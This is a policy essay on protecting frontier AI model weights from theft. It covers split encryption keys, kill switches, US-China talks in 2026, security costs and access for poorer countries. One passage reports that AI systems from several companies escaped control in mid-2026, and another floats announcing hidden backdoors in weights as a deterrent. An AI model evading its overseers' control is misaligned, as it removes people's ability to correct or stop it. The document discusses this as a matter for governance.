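Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights would need a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and two out of three members must agree before anyone can decrypt a file. The system picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 3x + 7, and gives each member a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line and read off the key. One member cannot, because countless lines pass through a single point. To require six members, the system uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also use a form of arithmetic in which too few points reveal nothing about the key.

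With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, any six could decrypt the weights. Six US allies could therefore do so without the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. To prevent this, the designers could encrypt the weights twice, once with a key that only the United States holds and once with a key that any five of the other eight founders can reconstruct. Decryption would then require the United States and at least five allies.

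If four of the nine founders withdrew and took their shares with them, the other five could not decrypt the weights, because decryption requires six shares. The project should therefore re-encrypt the weights and issue new shares as soon as one member leaves. Even then, any six founders who had kept their old shares could decrypt a surviving copy of the old file.

Split keys are least effective against a member that seizes a working data centre. They protect weights in storage but not in use, and a popular model is in use all day. Once the founders had unlocked the model in an American data centre, American troops could take the building and try to copy the weights from the machines, with only the chips' built-in protection to stop them.

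Members could place different layers of the model in different countries, so that no site held all of it. But each token would have to pass through nine countries in turn, which might take half a second, compared with about a fiftieth of a second in one building. Training would probably be impractical because it exchanges far more data.

### Kill switches and neutral hosts

Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for the project's data centres. A switch that needs a signal to shut down the chips is easy to defeat, because whoever seizes the site can cut the cable. It would be safer for the chips to stop unless they kept receiving signed permission from the members. However, if every founder could withhold permission, a single founder such as New Zealand could halt the whole project during a trade dispute. In a milder version, each founder could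 destroy only its own share of the chips.

Putting the hardware in a third country keeps it off the territory of the members most likely to seize it. Urenco's partners did something similar at the start when, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE, they put the German pilot plant in the Netherlands for political reasons. Germany later proposed an enrichment plant on land that a host country would place under IAEA control. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) considers this proposal among the more unrealistic of its kind, but judges that the sealed technology it would depend on is workable.

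A member that withdraws from a project with a neutral host leaves the hardware and the weights behind. But the host can seize the site or refuse to let a member use it. The IAEA contrasts Urenco's joint ownership with Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France whose partners paid in advance for a share of the output. Iran bought an indirect stake in Eurodif in the 1970s, fell out with France after its 1979 revolution, and never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A country that feared the same treatment over AI would want its own copy of the weights.

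Singapore would be less likely than the United States or China to keep a stolen model for itself, because both countries could punish it severely. But it would be less able to keep either country out. The members would have to supply much of the counterintelligence and armed protection that SL5 requires, which would again give their intelligence services access to the facility.

Under Forethought's plan, half the computing power would be in the United States, and the contractors would probably be American companies. If the United States took over the project, its allies might manage to lock the stored weights and switch off their own data centres. The United States would still have the people who knew how to train the next model and, unless the kill switches also worked on its territory, its half of the chips.

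## Keeping weights from terrorists as common ground between rivals

Rival countries that would never train a model together might still agree to keep their models away from terrorists. If a terrorist group used a stolen model to start a pandemic, the United States and China would both suffer, regardless of whose model it was. Hendrycks and colleagues make the fullest case for an agreement based on this shared interest.

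### The argument from nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state trying to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finished, and that this threat restrains the superpowers. Terrorists are less predictable, so the paper argues that states have to limit what terrorists can do instead of trying to deter them.

Keeping weights from terrorists doesn't require the superpowers to trust each other. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-preservation. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) because nobody gains if some goes missing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on three parts of AI, each with its own precedent.

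| What states would control | Precedent | Some proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Enriched uranium | Licences for sales and resales; inspections; chips that report their location |
| Weights and research ideas | Secret weapons designs and protocols | Staff vetting; limited access; shared intelligence on hackers |
| Use of public models | DNA suppliers that screen orders for pathogens | Models that refuse dangerous requests; identity checks |

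The comparison with fissile material applies mainly to chips, which inspectors can count. Weights are more like a recipe for a biological weapon, which stays available once someone publishes it. Guarding weights probably matters more than tracking chips for stopping terrorists, because a group could run a stolen model on very few chips.

Many of the measures for protecting weights are ordinary good practice, such as automatic screen locks and closed blinds during internal presentations. Governments would require penetration tests, let companies investigate job applicants more thoroughly, and warn companies about former employees whom other developers had fired as security risks. A developer could also announce that it had hidden backdoors in its weights that might expose a thief who used the weights to attack. The announcement, which could be a bluff, would probably worry a small terrorist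 group more than an intelligence service with its own AI researchers.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree to ban publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Without some such limit on open models, terrorists could download what the developers were guarding.

### A lower standard

Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that stops well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who might leak weights on principle. They think keeping out the other superpower would take years of extreme effort, and that American companies would lose many of their best people. At most of these companies, they write, at least one researcher in ten is a Chinese citizen, and many of the rest might not pass government vetting.

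Rival governments could agree on a standard for keeping weights from terrorists much sooner than on one that stops intelligence services. OpenAI and Anthropic are already roughly at SL3, which is meant to stop terrorist groups, so the agreement would mostly affect developers with weaker security. Neither government would have to wait for new buildings, or reveal how it protects its developers from the other's best spies.

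Even with a standard aimed at terrorists, a group that can't break into an SL3 site could buy the weights from someone who can. SL3 may also be too weak against the "small pariah states" that Hendrycks and colleagues count as rogue actors. The parties would also have to update the standard as AI makes ordinary criminals better at hacking.

### Why a state may want its rival's defences to stay weak

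Good security keeps out spies as well as terrorists. Suppose American intelligence finds a flaw in software that a Chinese developer uses to guard its weights. Telling Beijing about it would make the weights harder for terrorists to steal, but American spies would lose a way in.

How much this matters depends on the standard. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the United States values preventing a terrorist theft at 100 and getting its own copy of China's best model at 50.

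| China's improvement | Terrorists' chance of theft | Gain to the US | American spies' chance of theft | Loss to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From poor security to SL3 | Falls from 10% to 2% | 8 | Falls from 90% to 85% | 2.5 |
| From SL3 to SL5 | Falls from 2% to 0.1% | 1.9 | Falls from 85% to 10% | 37.5 |

With these numbers, the United States should help China reach SL3 but not SL5, and China could make the same calculation about American developers. The real values are unknown, but helping a rival reach SL3 will often look better than helping it move from SL3 to SL5, because basic measures stop far more terrorists than spies. SL3 is attractive partly because it lets both governments continue most of their espionage.

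Another reason for Hendrycks and colleagues to accept some spying is that their system of deterrence works only if each superpower can find out what the other is building. If one made its laboratories impenetrable, the other might fear a secret bid for dominance and attack early. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing weights as a covert action superpowers might take against each other, on the same level as quietly disrupting a training run. They hope inspections will reduce the need for espionage.

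A spy who steals a model creates another copy for terrorists to steal. Intelligence agencies have lost dangerous software before, apparently including code used in the WannaCry attack. An agreement that tolerated spying should require each government to guard every dangerous model it holds, regardless of how it got the model. The wording would matter because no government would admit to holding a stolen model.

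### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in connection with three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026, the first in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

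That is close to the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it isn't clearly about weights. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) describes the aim as stopping these groups from exploiting the models, which a terrorist with an ordinary subscription could do without stealing the weights.

The official record from May is much less detailed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Iran, North Korea, aircraft and beef, but not AI. Five days after Bessent's interview, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The newsletter aisafetychina notes that China's announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, so Bessent is the only source for the aim of stopping non-state actors.

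On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how this would work. China's commerce ministry then confirmed that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. On the day of that announcement, Roytburg reports, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail.

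Two days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments put the incident channel in writing. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a dialogue on AI in November. The White House added that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ABC News' account of the statements includes nothing about weights or non-state actors.

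The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not a joint commitment.

The next day, Bessent said in an interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement, which would cover how governments use their own models, not how they guard them.

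| Meeting | Formally announced | Said only by officials | Weights | Non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China confirmed a dialogue on AI; the US fact sheet left AI out | A protocol on best practices | Not explicitly | Yes, by Bessent |
| New York and Washington, September | An incident channel and a further dialogue | The US idea of a national security threshold for incidents | None reported | None reported |
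| Shenzhen, November | Xi's call for cooperation on safety and human control | Human involvement in military decisions | None reported | None reported |

The incident channel is the most useful result for weight security, because either government could use it to warn the other of a theft. The two sides would first have to agree that a theft counts as an incident. They may have been thinking mainly of AI systems that escape control, since models from several companies did so that summer. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) mentions cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

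Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two countries to recognise shared vulnerabilities but doesn't require them to trust each other first. He wants named contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. Experience suggests that a contact list isn't enough. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the two countries will use the channel effectively. Lim and Kok also note that companies have no part in the channel, a serious gap because a developer will usually be the first to learn that someone has stolen its weights.

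Prescott (2026) writes in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the September summit may come to look like a fatal blunder because the two governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. That may be too harsh on a first step, but it seems fair for weights, because a warning after a theft can help hospitals prepare but can't get the weights back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a different order to the UN Security Council. According to Roytburg, he wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify commitments, and finally set up a global alert system.

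### Accusations of theft

Cooperation on security is hard to defend at home when each government thinks the other steals from it. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. The American accusations about distillation came less than two weeks before the New York talks. Semafor found that American opinion on the AI dialogue did not divide neatly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a former diplomat, was open to it but wanted to see the details, while critics thought it could backfire.

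The two countries have a precedent in nuclear security. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated the technology in Beijing. The next year, a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the cooperation stopped. It later resumed, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing.

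The two sides still shared an interest in guarding nuclear material in 1999, but that wasn't enough to save the programme. An agreement on weights would be just as exposed to a spy scandal. Negotiators could make it sturdier by separating it from the dispute over distillation and by keeping the duty to warn in force even if the parties suspended everything else.

### Who counts as a rogue actor

Bessent spoke only of non-state actors, but Hendrycks and colleagues also include small pariah states. China would probably reject that wider definition if it covered North Korea, its treaty ally. Including Iran would be difficult too. Axios reports that shortly before the May summit, the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing satellite images that helped Iran attack American forces. Yet the White House's May fact sheet says both leaders agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon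 and shared the goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. The two governments might therefore agree to keep dangerous models from a particular country even if they don't agree to call that country a rogue state.

Terrorist groups are only a little easier for rivals to agree on. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that China considers a major threat, from one of its terrorism lists. For years, China blocked UN sanctions on Masood Azhar, the leader of a militant group in Pakistan, before accepting them in 2019.

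A duty to prevent theft can avoid much of this dispute. A developer has to keep out everyone who lacks permission, so it doesn't need to know which intruders are terrorists. A definition matters more for deliberate transfers. The parties could borrow one from Resolution 1540, which already binds both countries and defines a non-state actor as anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority. That definition would not cover pariah states, which is a real loss, but the parties may have to accept it to reach an agreement.

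Proxies are a harder problem, because a criminal gang may be working for a government. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking for China's security agencies. The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes chose its own targets and then tried to sell the data it stole to the Chinese government. China also regularly accuses American agencies of hacking.

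A proxy with a state's tools could get through defences designed to stop criminals, and the state could deny involvement. The agreement could hold each party responsible for thieves it directs, equips or knowingly shelters, but other governments would struggle to prove the connection. A government's own interests may restrain it more, because a contractor it hires to steal a dangerous model could keep a copy and sell it to someone else.

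### What nuclear rivals shared and withheld

During the Cold War, the United States sometimes wanted its main enemy to guard nuclear weapons better. In the early 1960s it began fitting its own weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent arming without a code. In December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the American approach to weapons safety in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. He explained the general idea but not how to build the locks.

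The United States was more cautious with China. In the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly refused a Chinese request for help with such locks because helping would have revealed too much about the design of American weapons. When the United States offered to help secure Pakistan's arsenal after 2001, Pakistan accepted equipment such as night-vision goggles, but its officials feared that American locks would contain a secret way to disable their weapons. A Chinese developer would have similar doubts about security hardware from the United States.

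The largest programme began in late 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, when the US Congress approved up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the law. The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for secure rail cars, armoured blankets to protect warheads during transport, and the destruction of missiles and submarines. Over two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. The US Department of Energy also worked to improve fences, cameras and accounting at sites with nuclear material.

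Russia accepted the money and equipment but kept Americans out of the plants where it assembled and dismantled warheads, and the two sides argued for years about access to other sites. American officials therefore could not always confirm that the equipment was in use. In 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation on securing nuclear material inside its borders.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Nunn-Lugar as a model for urging China to safeguard its AI chips. The precedent is encouraging, but Russia in the 1990s was short of money and no longer in an arms race with the United States, whereas China can pay for its own security and is trying to catch up in AI. The United States also had plenty of plutonium and no plan to steal Russia's, so it lost very little when Russia's security improved. A Chinese model might be worth copying, so better security for it could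 deprive the United States of valuable intelligence.

The 1962 speech is a better precedent for securing weights. Each government could publish defensive methods that work even when attackers know them, such as physical caps on outgoing data. The other could then build its own version from parts it trusts. Neither would have to visit a foreign data centre or install its rival's equipment.

Governments could also warn each other about particular plots, as rivals already do for ordinary terrorism. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked Trump for CIA information that had helped Russia stop a planned attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia about possible attacks on concerts in Moscow. Putin dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. If either government uses the US-China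 incident channel to warn that terrorists are trying to steal a model, the other will have to decide quickly whether to believe it.

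## Who pays for security and who is shut out

Protecting model weights from theft at the highest security levels costs more than most developers and many governments can afford, so a treaty that required those levels everywhere could leave frontier AI to a few companies in the United States and China.

### What high security costs

Published estimates are few and rough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo helped define SL5 as first author of RAND's 2024 report. But the estimate covers whole data centres and presumably includes chips and power that a developer would buy anyway, so the extra cost of security could be much lower.

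The United States could afford even the full $30 billion programme. That is about a tenth of American private investment in AI in 2025, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites as $285.9 billion.

Security also takes staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as expecting its ASL-3 security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of employees. That standard mainly addresses attackers weaker than the best state hackers, so SL5 would probably need a larger share. Audits are cheap by comparison. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that they would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level of assurance and several million dollars a year for the top two.

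Developers may fear slower research more than any other burden of weight security. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding in the enclaves that hold weights, so researchers would have to get code tested and signed before running it there. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present in secure areas at all times, and one of them would have to escort anyone without that clearance.

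If these rules slowed a developer's research by 10%, the developer would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, and a six-month lead over a rival still working at the original pace would last five years. If research slowed by half, the lead would last one year. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage says he thinks weights in particular are a good thing to protect. He disagrees with the view that stopping state attackers would slow research too much to be worthwhile, though he considers it reasonable.

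Preparation also takes years. Nevo wants the US government to coordinate a two- to three-year effort, while *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* warns that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, expect the work to be "expensive, disruptive, and politically fraught".

Left alone, companies will probably spend too little on security. Nevo gives two reasons. A developer suffers only a fraction of the harm that a theft could cause, and a developer that tightens security alone falls behind its competitors. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris much the same about that company's leaders, though he stressed that he was guessing. A security requirement that applied to every developer would solve the second problem, because all of them would accept the same delay.

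### One bill, two developers

Some security costs grow with the developer's size. A company with more employees has more people to vet, and one with more chips needs more shielded racks. Other costs are roughly fixed, such as designing an isolated network, running attack tests, carrying out audits, and staffing the smallest possible secure site. SL5 requires protection against an attacker with up to $1 billion, regardless of the target's size, so a small company can't manage with a proportionally weaker defence.

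The rule that two cleared people must always be present requires 336 hours of staff time a week at a site that never closes. That is 8.4 people on 40-hour weeks, or about ten after allowing for holidays and illness. The table uses a made-up figure of $50 million a year for the site, its staff and all other fixed costs, and applies it to two imaginary developers.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
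|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5,000 | 50 |
| Annual spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Ten cleared staff, as a share of employees | 0.2% | 20% |
| $50 million bill, as a share of spending | 0.5% | 50% |

The expense would hardly affect the large developer, but the small one would have to halve its research, find new investors or stop making models that fall under the rule. The small developer's security bill would exceed the $41 million that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives as the cost of GPT-4's training run, although RAND's figure for that run was higher.

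### The equity objection

Critics of a uniform standard can point out that two countries already control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A standard that only the richest developers could meet would reinforce this concentration, even if its drafters didn't intend it to. It would also give those two countries a respectable reason to refuse chips or models to everyone else.

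Other governments have recently seen how quickly they can lose access to American models. The American export controls of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Foreign access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order at first made no exception for allies, and that the French president warned Europeans could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

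Access to chips also depends on American permission. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption, so an American company could equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company.

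The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights. The United States has therefore tightened access to chips while dropping the rule that would have protected models directly. A government on the list could reasonably doubt that better weight security would lead to better treatment.

Brazil's government was still assessing the rule's effects in mid-November, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the rule is not a general embargo but could affect the government's purchase of a supercomputer. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the United States for never explaining why it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs. The AI Diffusion Rule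 similarly left Switzerland, Portugal and the Baltic states out of its top tier.

### What other countries say they want

These countries' public statements are mostly about who makes the rules and who can use the technology. Both questions are relevant to a treaty, though few of the statements are about weight security.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to their being given standards they had not adequately helped to write. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. At the same meeting, Pakistan warned about safety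 measures that deny technology.

Researchers tend to put more weight on practical access. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers' choice of model depends on affordability, access and agency. The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) argues that South-east Asia needs AI that is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible. Grigorian (2026) observes in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that heavily indebted governments have little money for expensive AI policies, and sees more promise in helping businesses use the technology.

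The two largest AI powers, the United States and China, are making these countries different offers. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the G7 discussed access to American models for "trusted partners" while China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. Xi Jinping announced that organisation in Shanghai in July, with 29 founding members, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates there warned that advanced computing could become concentrated in rich economies. A weight security treaty that gave these countries obligations and no benefits would look worse to them than either offer.

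### The case against exemptions

The obvious answer to the equity objection is to exempt poorer countries or give them longer to comply. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, let developing countries start their controls ten years later. The delay was tolerable because each extra tonne of a chemical did only a little more damage.

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so exempting a single site can raise the risk of theft substantially. Suppose ten sites hold the same dangerous model, and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. If one site is exempt and its risk is 20%, the chance rises to 26.9%, even before thieves learn of the exemption and concentrate on that site. Developers might also move there to avoid the expense of security, as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax rules.

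The theft of model weights would harm poorer countries too, perhaps more than rich ones. Woodward and Rogoyski point to underfunded organisations with old computer systems, which face stronger attackers but can't make good use of AI for defence. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government with ransomware. Such a country has much to gain from strict weight security in other countries.

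This argument is convincing for a model that would be dangerous if stolen, wherever it is held. It doesn't justify imposing SL5 on a start-up in Nairobi or Lima whose model is no better than one anyone can download, because expensive security achieves little when an equivalent model is freely available. Exemptions should therefore depend on the model rather than its owner's wealth, and easier security terms for small firms are flawed for the same reason.

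### Duties that rise with danger

Several treaty proposals already have more than one tier. A plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, would let only an international laboratory develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk and would ban those with "unacceptable" risk until adequate safeguards existed. A weight treaty could set security requirements in similar tiers. A model that adds nothing to what is publicly available might need no special protection, one that would help criminals might need SL3, and one that a major power would make it a top priority to steal would need SL5.

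Most small developers would then pay little, but one that succeeds could suddenly need much stronger security. GLM-5.3 showed that post-training can make a model far better at hacking within one release, while an SL5 site takes years to build. A small company could find that its new model needs protection it could not build before 2029. It might be tempted to test less carefully, because a bad result would be so expensive.

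### Shared hosting and assistance

Such a company could keep its model at a shared secure site. Nevo proposes government-funded pilot facilities that could also serve as "emergency" sites for models found after training to need strong protection. If ten small developers split the hypothetical $50 million cost equally, each would pay $5 million, or 5% of its spending.

The developers and their governments would have to trust whoever ran the site. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states pool their capability by region, and Brazil or Kenya might accept a regional site more easily than one in Virginia. But a regional operator in Brazil or Singapore would now need American licences for its chips. The US government could make such sites possible by promising in advance to approve chips for any site that passed a published security inspection. A shared site also faces the insider risks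 of a joint laboratory, though each developer's weights could stay encrypted under its own key when not in use.

An assistance fund could cover the rest. The Montreal Protocol's fund pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of complying. The same principle would suit model weights, because donors would pay for guards, vetting and shielding but not for a competitor's chips. A 1% levy on American private AI investment at its 2025 level would raise about $2.9 billion a year, enough for 57 sites at $50 million each. Very few countries have a model that needs such a site, so most of the money could go to hospitals and power companies that a stolen model might be used to attack. The fund should give grants, given the debts that Grigorian describes.

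Countries that help others pay for weight security would benefit too, since a theft of weights anywhere could harm them. But they would hesitate to help a country that might become a rival, and the recipient might not want foreign engineers to know its defences. Even with funding, trustworthy staff and a competent counterintelligence service take time to develop.

### Access in return for not holding weights

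A country can avoid the cost of securing dangerous weights by not holding any. In exchange, a treaty could guarantee it access to models that run elsewhere. States made a similar exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Under Article VI, all parties also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

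The suppliers kept part of this bargain. The IAEA helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in areas such as cancer treatment and farming, although its main fund for this work relies on voluntary contributions. But after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on stricter export rules. Many developing countries have complained ever since that these rules restrict trade that Article IV promised them. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the NPT and had built nuclear weapons, giving it much of the reward promised to countries that had kept their side of the bargain. Frustration over disarmament also grew, and in 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

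*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, applies the complaint to AI. It argues that after President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, the United States in practice only "leased" its expertise, and that it now offers AI on the same terms. Pakistan is an awkward source for this complaint, because it never joined the NPT and built its bomb partly with stolen designs. But the essay's point about dependence is sound, and the June 2026 cut-off supports it.

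In one respect, a guarantee of AI access would be easier to break than a promise of nuclear fuel. A reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its operator can store spare fuel. A hospital that uses a foreign model can't store the service, so it loses access as soon as the supplier switches it off. The supplier may also be able to read the hospital's requests or quietly provide a weaker version of the model.

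Since 2019, the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan has held low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. Countries that use it don't have to give up the right to enrich uranium themselves, because many developing states opposed any such condition. Those states would probably object just as strongly to a permanent ban on holding powerful models.

Access guarantees would therefore be more credible with terms like these:

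- The country gives up only models above a stated level of danger, and can still hold and modify weaker ones.
- Suppliers in at least two countries provide access, at the price and quality that their domestic customers get.
- A supplier gives a year's notice before withdrawing a model. In an emergency it can suspend the model at once, but only if it does so for its own citizens too.
- Sealed servers in the customer's region keep the model running during the notice period.
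- If access ends in breach of these terms, so does the promise not to hold equivalent weights. The duty to guard any that the country then acquires remains.

The last term gives suppliers a reason to keep their promises, because they would not want more countries to hold dangerous models. The threat is weak when a country could neither train nor obtain such a model. The United States would also dislike the emergency rule, because its own June order targeted foreigners.

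Even good terms of access might not satisfy countries that can afford to build their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe built the Galileo satellite navigation system, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because Washington could deny it GPS in a crisis. A guarantee of access is worth more to a country that could never afford to build its own models, but it would not address Kayikwamba Wagner's complaint about standards that others write. Addressing that complaint would require giving countries without frontier developers seats on the expert body that sets the security levels and decides which models are too dangerous for them to hold.
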